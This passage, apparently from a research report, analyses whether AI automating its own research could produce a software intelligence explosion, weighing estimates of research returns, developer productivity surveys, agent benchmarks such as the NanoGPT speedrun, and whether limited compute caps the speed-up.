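### More researchers or better researchers

The step from A to E in the derivation treats better software as equivalent to more AI researchers. This is reasonable if a new method lets the same model run on less compute. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something like a lower bound, since a developer could also choose to make its AI researchers cleverer. If a method makes a model more capable, E = kA holds only if an improvement in training efficiency is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the equation implies.

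Another problem is that the estimates of r for AI mostly use efficiency in training models, while the size of the AI workforce depends on efficiency in running them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Tadepalli's model separates the two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips have to be spread more thinly across them. Each kind of progress has its own value of r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one.

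Tadepalli estimates that r for efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, which differ widely. In two of them, the compute needed for fixed performance halves every eight or nine months. The third, which includes only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, is a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

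For capability, r is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli started from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He calculated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs a human. The high value of r is less secure than it looks, because the calculation depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, and only 15 of the 96 tasks he used took people more than four hours.

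Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges for his inputs. Both kinds of r were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the r for capability was above 1 in another 37%, only the r for efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He also leaves experiment compute out of his model, in which AI never quite automates all research.

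The result is most useful for showing the importance of measuring efficiency progress. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would reduce the uncertainty more than exact knowledge of all the other inputs together. AI companies have these data for their own models, but public estimates have to rely on prices and open-weight models.

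### Values to use for r

On this evidence, r is about as likely to be a little below 1 as it is to be well above 1. The table shows what three values of r would mean if λ were 1 and the first doubling took 4.5 months. It leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

| r | Basis | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The estimate for computer chess, slightly below the compute-adjusted estimate for OpenAI | Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last |
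| 1.2 | Close to the estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and the running costs of language models | Progress is ten times as fast after about 37 months and 20 doublings |
| 1.9 | The estimate for language models based on papers | Progress is ten times as fast after about 15 months and 7 doublings |

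## Check how much AI already speeds up AI research

The values of r in the table above apply once AI does all the research. In late 2026, people still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Whether progress can accelerate at this stage depends on how much each better model adds to the research behind the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this acceleration.

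### A test for the stage before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. This happens if:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research (r in the previous section) to 1, because software efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They count compute as part of research effort, so their value is close to the compute-adjusted estimate of 0.96.

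Capability per unit of efficiency is how much more capable a model becomes as its software becomes more efficient. Across the models Epoch AI has scored, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute.

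Nobody knows the remaining term, the research effort that each additional ECI point brings. Call it x:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

A developer therefore passes the test if one more ECI point adds about 15% to its research effort. At exactly that value, a 10% gain in efficiency makes the next model about 0.6 points better, those 0.6 points add about 10% to research effort, and the extra effort is just enough to find the next 10% in the same time. (Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, the last two terms multiply to 1 by Ord's formula, and the test becomes r > 1.)

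One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a 15% gain per point is a high requirement. To see whether past models came close, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers were claiming a fourfold gain. Even if that were true, each point would have added only ln(4)/16, or about 9%, and the three terms would multiply to 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

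The result depends on r. The threshold would fall to 13% per point if r were 1.2, and to 8% if r were 1.9. The claimed 9% would just exceed the lower threshold. But the estimate of 1.9 leaves out the growth of compute, and the fourfold gain is also doubtful.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last eight, each would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. In an informal METR note, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

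### What developers report

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers, which also relied on people's own estimates, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

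We have good reason to distrust such estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

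Counts of code don't rely on staff to judge their own productivity, but they measure the amount of code written rather than the speed of research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the company's code as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the work would never have been done without Claude. In April, for example, it made over 800 fixes that a supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have paid a person to make those fixes, so they are worth less than four years of research.

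Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is the company's most useful statement for the test.

This is compatible with a fourfold gain for individual researchers, because researchers are only one input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one-third and compute has the rest, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The table shows the test calculation for each claim, with r at 1 and the gain spread over 16 ECI points except in the last row.

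| Assumption | Research effort multiplied by | Added per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey (1.4 to 2 times), labour a third of research | 1.1 to 1.3 | about 1% | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Anthropic's poll (4 times), labour a third of research | 1.6 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Research twice as fast, which Anthropic did not yet believe | 2 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic's poll, all of it counted as research effort | 4 | 9% | 0.56 |
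| The same, but all within the last eight points | 4 | 17% | 1.13 |

The second row looks like the best guess for the middle of 2026. A product below 1 still speeds up software progress. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, a product of 0.19 would eventually make progress about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and a product of 0.56 would make it 2.3 times as fast.

### How much of the work Claude leads

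In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% at AL4 in February, and none was at AL5.

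IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each an automation level. The index therefore relies on Claude to rate Claude's own contribution, using records from the company that sells it. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who could check the ratings.

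Even if the ratings are right, they measure the share of work that AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose the index's shares were shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, staff would work 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If they also worked twice as fast on the 64% where Claude collaborates, they would be 2.4 times as fast overall. Anthropic cites the principle behind this arithmetic, Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The company has already reached one such limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

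The rise from 1% to 26% in six months probably exaggerates the change. A task counts only when it moves from "collaborates" to "leads", and many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February. For the same reason, the index could jump again without a comparable jump in the speed of research.

OpenAI has published less that bears on the test. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, from July: the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold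 in six months. This shows how much more compute OpenAI was willing to devote to AI labour. But outsiders can't tell whether the new share is large without knowing the starting share, and the figure doesn't measure how much research came out. If the added AI labour did not make software improve faster, that would mean r had fallen.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. The developers have published more since then, but they still choose which figures to release.

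The pace of the ECI is one measure that no developer controls. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the top score rose by about 16 points a year, hardly faster than Epoch's longer trends. If research speed had doubled in 2025, the pace would probably have increased more. A more recent doubling might not show yet, because a score changes only after a developer builds the improvements into a model.

### Tests of what agents can do alone

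Anthropic also tests Claude's research skills itself. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

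Research also requires choosing what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that knew how each session ended judged the suggestions, and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's in 64% of cases. This comparison favored the model, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

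The best result on open-ended research comes from an AI safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of a performance gap each method closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

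An outside test has to use a problem that people have already worked hard on, so that no easy gains are left. One such problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as possible. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in the spring of 2026. Some of their ideas have proved useful well beyond the contest. For instance, Moonshot trained its large Kimi K2 model with Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the speedrun.

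In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how original they were. Four credited an AI agent together with a person, and none of these was a deep idea, though one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR warns that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records picked at random would look much the same. Shallow ideas still matter a great deal, since shallow and moderate changes together account for a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold.

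In July, METR (2026) tested six models on the speedrun and compared what they achieved with what the same money would have bought in human labour. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge suggested that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Each agent started from a record set in March and had up to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 over five days. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same gain. The agent achieves more than a person would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

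GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Each gain was roughly equal to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

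METR concludes that autonomous agents had barely affected the speedrun so far. Its dollar figures are rough, since Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1%, but $120 if they needed $1,000. Chips accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks that a better set-up would have used far fewer experiments but probably wouldn't have found much larger gains. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most AI research happens now.

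Newer models do better, at least on an easier version of the task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives results for 18 models on a related contest, in which the agents start from a weak baseline and try to reach the human record. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap in its best run, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5's run lasted almost nine days, compared with three for Opus 4.8. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% and Opus 4.8 had closed 16%. No model reached the human record. Models may have seen some of the record-setters' ideas in training, a problem METR found when it started agents from an older speedrun record.

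On the same test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52% of the distance, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Fable 5 was clearly ahead of it. If the leader's best model is no better at research than a rival's, automation gives the leader little extra speed over that rival.

### Why running an agent twice does not help twice as much

Even if Opus 4.8 can find a 1.5% improvement, a company can't collect a hundred improvements by running it a hundred times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly but cannot reach the high ones, while a person picks more slowly but can reach them all.

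Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low. Each $1,000 spent on the robot picks 90% of the remaining low apples, and each $1,000 spent on a person picks 30% of all the remaining apples. Spending $1,000 therefore picks 36 apples with the robot or 30 with a person, and spending $2,000 picks about 40 with the robot or 51 with a person. Spending more on the robot after that picks almost no more apples until somebody builds a taller one.

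A better model therefore produces a jump in progress, after which research returns to the human pace. In the previous section's models, by contrast, better AI makes research permanently faster. Some recent successes are consistent with this pattern of temporary jumps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own small training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, most of them small adjustments to settings, and together they cut the training time by roughly 11%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, before getting stuck, an agent in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional would in a week to a month.

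A leader in this world would gain less than it would from a permanent speed-up. It makes the easy improvements when it gets a new model, and a follower makes the same ones four months later, when it has a model as good. The leader's jump opens a gap, which the follower's jump then closes. The gap would grow from one generation to the next only if each jump improved the next model's research ability by more than the jump before it. This is Cunningham and Shetty's condition for a self-sustaining loop, and whether it is met depends on how many useful ideas are just beyond the reach of present models.

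The apple-picking model leaves out two things that would speed up progress. AI also helps people pick the high apples, and each new human discovery may bring more apples within the robot's reach. For example, Muon has settings that an agent can tune.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI could pass the three-term test and still be less useful than hoped outside the laboratory, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration narrow if it is limited to those abilities and similar tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Broad abilities, which matter for the wider economy, might improve much more slowly because they depend on scarce data or on feedback that takes months.

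Narrow acceleration is also likely to come in spurts, because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Even a million-fold improvement would bring the total gain to just under twofold. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

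AI agents will probably do best at work that takes little compute to check, such as reducing the compute needed to run models. Designing a new model architecture is harder, because developers may have to train a large model to find out whether it works. Efficiency gains could still start a spurt of progress quickly, since they immediately let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether the spurt continued would depend on progress in the parts of research that AI had not helped with.

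A speedup that ended after a twofold gain would not put a leader far ahead. A longer acceleration would affect the balance of power more, even if it was narrow and never reached most of the economy. Hacking could improve along with programming, because it is easy to check reliably whether a model has found a flaw in a program. A leader might then be far ahead at hacking while its models were only slightly better than its rivals' at running a business or negotiating.

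## Test whether experiments are limited by computing power

The values of r used so far come from years when developers kept buying more compute, so they don't show how much a much larger AI workforce could speed up research with a fixed supply of chips. The speed-up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments.

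### How scarce compute caps the speed-up

Economists often combine two inputs of this kind in a constant-elasticity production function. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, total research effort F is:

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much compute currently contributes. Doubling both inputs doubles F, which replaces E in the research equation.

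Now choose units in which K and L are both 1 today, so that F is also 1. Keep K at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term drops out of the brackets. What remains is the highest value F can reach:

cap = γ^(1/ρ) = (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how much faster research would go than today if compute and labour had equal weights and λ were 1.

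| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no cap |

With ten times the labour, research speeds up 2.8-fold if the cap is 32 and 3.2-fold if there is no cap. A developer could hardly notice the difference, so its experience with early AI researchers would be a poor guide to what a thousand times the labour could do.

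The cap also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending. This suggests a γ of about two-thirds, because a company that spends well gives each input a share of the budget equal to its weight. With that γ, the caps fall to 1.5, 2.6 and 7.6.

At a σ of exactly 1 there is no cap, but fixed compute still weakens the loop. Each doubling of labour adds only 1 − γ of a doubling to research effort, so progress accelerates only if (1 − γ)·r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill set γ at two-thirds, which cuts their estimates of r to a third. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition returns to r > 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible because human researchers alone could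 then have set off an explosion.

A temporary burst could still increase a leader's advantage. In the research equation, the pace of progress is F^λ/A^β, and F cannot exceed the cap. The pace therefore returns to today's level by the time A^β equals cap^λ, which happens when software has improved by a factor of cap^r. With r at 1.2, that factor is 2.3 if σ is 0.5, 7 if σ is 0.7, and 64 if σ is 0.83. A leader that completed the burst before its rival began could widen the capability gap by at most that factor.

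### What companies bought as compute became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. If a company minimises its costs, the production function implies:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

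So σ is the slope of a line. When researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rises by about 5% if σ is 0.5 and by about 20% if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They got staff numbers from a business database, which did not separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

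The analysis has two versions. The raw-compute version counts all research compute and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If σ is that high, researchers could easily make up for missing chips, and limited compute would not cap progress.

The frontier-experiments version counts only how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor *x* for how well small experiments predict large ones. For example, *x* is 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

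The answers are opposite because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If we use the price of compute, which fell, this shift suggests that compute was replacing people, but if we use the price of large experiments, which rose, it suggests that people could not replace those experiments.

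Whitfill and Wu repeated both versions with other samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
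| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but one of the raw-compute estimates of σ is 0.89, which is below 1. With equal weights, that value would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times, so it would hardly constrain a leader. But it shows that the raw-compute version does not reliably put σ above 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards doesn't either, because its standard error is 0.67.

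The frontier-experiments version has a worse problem, which is that it assumes a constant number of frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, the ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The analysis also holds training compute fixed, so only the number of employees can vary. The estimate near zero therefore means that companies did not employ fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute. Companies racing to hire scarce talent might behave that way even if researchers could replace experiments quite well.

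Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Where the research compute goes

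The ratio of one-third looks doubtful next to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion, and put total research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion.

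Epoch then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final training runs of the models it released or announced. For GPT-4.5, for example, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or 10% of spending on R&D compute. The other 90% went to experiments, basic research, the production of artificial training data and models OpenAI never released. The reported spending figures are also uncertain, because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over.

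For each dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute. Whitfill and Wu, who started from the training compute of known models, assumed 33 cents. A wrong ratio would not distort their estimates if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Smaller companies also spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use documents that two Chinese companies published before their stock market listings to estimate that final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about a video model, and would be about 12% without the company's video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of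 actual computation than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

The budgets are evidence about γ rather than σ, because they show that developers value experiments highly but not whether more thinking by researchers could replace them. A company would spend this much on experiments if every idea needed a test, but also if testing ideas were cheaper than paying people to think harder about them.

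A developer could not get round the limit by giving up final training runs, because that would leave it only about 11% more compute for everything else. It also needs chips to run its AI researchers. If they took half the compute now used for experiments, the cap would halve, because it is proportional to K.

In practice, compute grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its experiments got three times as much compute, the cap would triple too. But any rival that bought chips at the same rate would raise its cap just as fast.

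Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers skip some of these experiments. If they do, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

### Can AI researchers manage with smaller experiments?

People who think compute is the bottleneck argue that nobody can tell from theory alone which changes will improve a model, and that the remaining ideas take more and more experiments to find. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most helpful improvements for large models also take the most compute to find and test.

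In a blog post, Epoch researchers concluded that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They had no estimate of σ for AI, so they used one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The post does not explain the tenfold limit, but the formula cap^r gives a similar limit of sevenfold when r is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, is the most detailed reply. Davidson first argues against using estimates of σ from the wider economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. These usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress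 would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. σ also tends to be higher in the long run, because firms reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers could do this in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they do not establish a higher one. Eight guesses are weak evidence. And AI researchers might have to run experiments to find out which new way of working is best.

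Davidson then argues from the cap itself. Unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could speed up every part of the code, choose and design experiments better, make them smaller, and stop failing ones early. A washing-machine factory has no comparable way to save on machinery. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This range rests on informed judgement rather than measurement. His conversion from the cap to σ also assumes equal weights. If γ were two-thirds, a cap of 30 would require a σ of about 0.89, so it is safer to argue about the cap directly.

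His most important point is that if a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Eth and Davidson likewise note that past improvements in algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments. Better software would then increase both inputs, the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. If both doubled with each doubling of software, F would double too, whatever the value of σ. The cap would disappear, and the condition for acceleration would again be r > 1.

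*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* builds this feedback into the research equation. It criticises the constant-elasticity function for describing only how inputs combine at one moment, because an explosion depends on whether earlier discoveries make the same chips more productive later. It also attributes much of the disagreement between forecasters to the unknown size of the improvement those discoveries would bring to AI researchers. It counts Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch and later founders of Mechanize, among the sceptics.

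But reducing the computing power each experiment needs may not help if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. A more efficient method improves both the experiments and the final model. If a developer uses all its training compute on each new model, a test at a tenth of full size still takes a tenth of that compute. The efficiency gains therefore cancel out in Whitfill and Wu's formula.

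Davidson has two answers. The first is that researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests, which would raise *x*. If tests at a thousandth of full size became as informative as tests at a hundredth had been, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that some predictions from very small scales already work, and that more research could improve them. But they say researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments. A loop could keep going this way only if *x* kept rising, so one big improvement would not be enough.

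His other answer is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen substantially over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero with a constant *x*, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew at the same time.

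Davidson's final estimate is a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, far more than in the burst calculated above. If σ were 0.83 and experiments still needed as much compute as they do now, r would have to be about 3.3 for software to improve that much before progress slowed to today's pace. So his estimate depends on experiments needing less compute, or on σ being very close to 1.

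### A thought experiment with three companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* instead describes a hypothetical company with much less labour than today's developers. All three companies in the table get the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Time | Researchers and engineers | Quality | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
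| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | All like the median employee of a leading developer | 15 |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like today's staff after rapid hiring | 4,000 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All like the world's best 100 | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a developer with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, and the author guesses a tenth as much or less. Unless today's mix of labour and compute happens to be special, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain, which the author's best guess puts at about 20-fold.

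The argument's weak point is its assumption that gains mirror losses. Farmers who lose most of their water lose most of their wheat, but many times more water would not multiply the harvest by as much. The constant-elasticity function behaves the same way. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, SlowCorp achieves about a sixtieth as much as NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp achieves less than five times as much (ignoring differences in quality). Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still believe that AutomatedCorp's gains have a low cap. A 20-fold gain for AutomatedCorp would fit a σ of about 0.89.

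The essay replies that today's mix of inputs is unlikely to be special, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. It also gives the example of aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do, who could argue just as confidently, but wrongly, that faster thinking would not help them.

A commenter objected that sceptics see the number of near-frontier experiments as the bottleneck, and that this number did not grow in that time. The author suggested that a developer could then deliberately aim for smaller models. It might use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, so that it could run many more experiments close to those models' full size. This would work only if small models were good enough to learn from. The commenter doubted that researchers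 could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The thought experiment makes a cap of 2 hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether the cap is closer to 5 or 30. For assessing the balance of power, a cap of 5 is a reasonable cautious assumption, and 32 a reasonable middle one. Experiments that need less computing power might also remove the cap, and this is too likely to ignore.

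### How to measure σ

The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. In principle, the three answers determine λ, γ and σ. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, λ is 1. If doubling compute helps more than doubling staff, γ is above one-half. The lower σ is, the less it helps to double only one input.

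The survey would probably measure γ but not σ. With λ at 1 and equal weights, doubling the researchers increases progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 38% if it is 0.7, by 40% if it is 0.83, and by 41% if it is 1. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these values. A useful test has to change the ratio of labour to compute much more. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 2.0, 3.7, 6.0 or 10 times as fast for the same values of σ.

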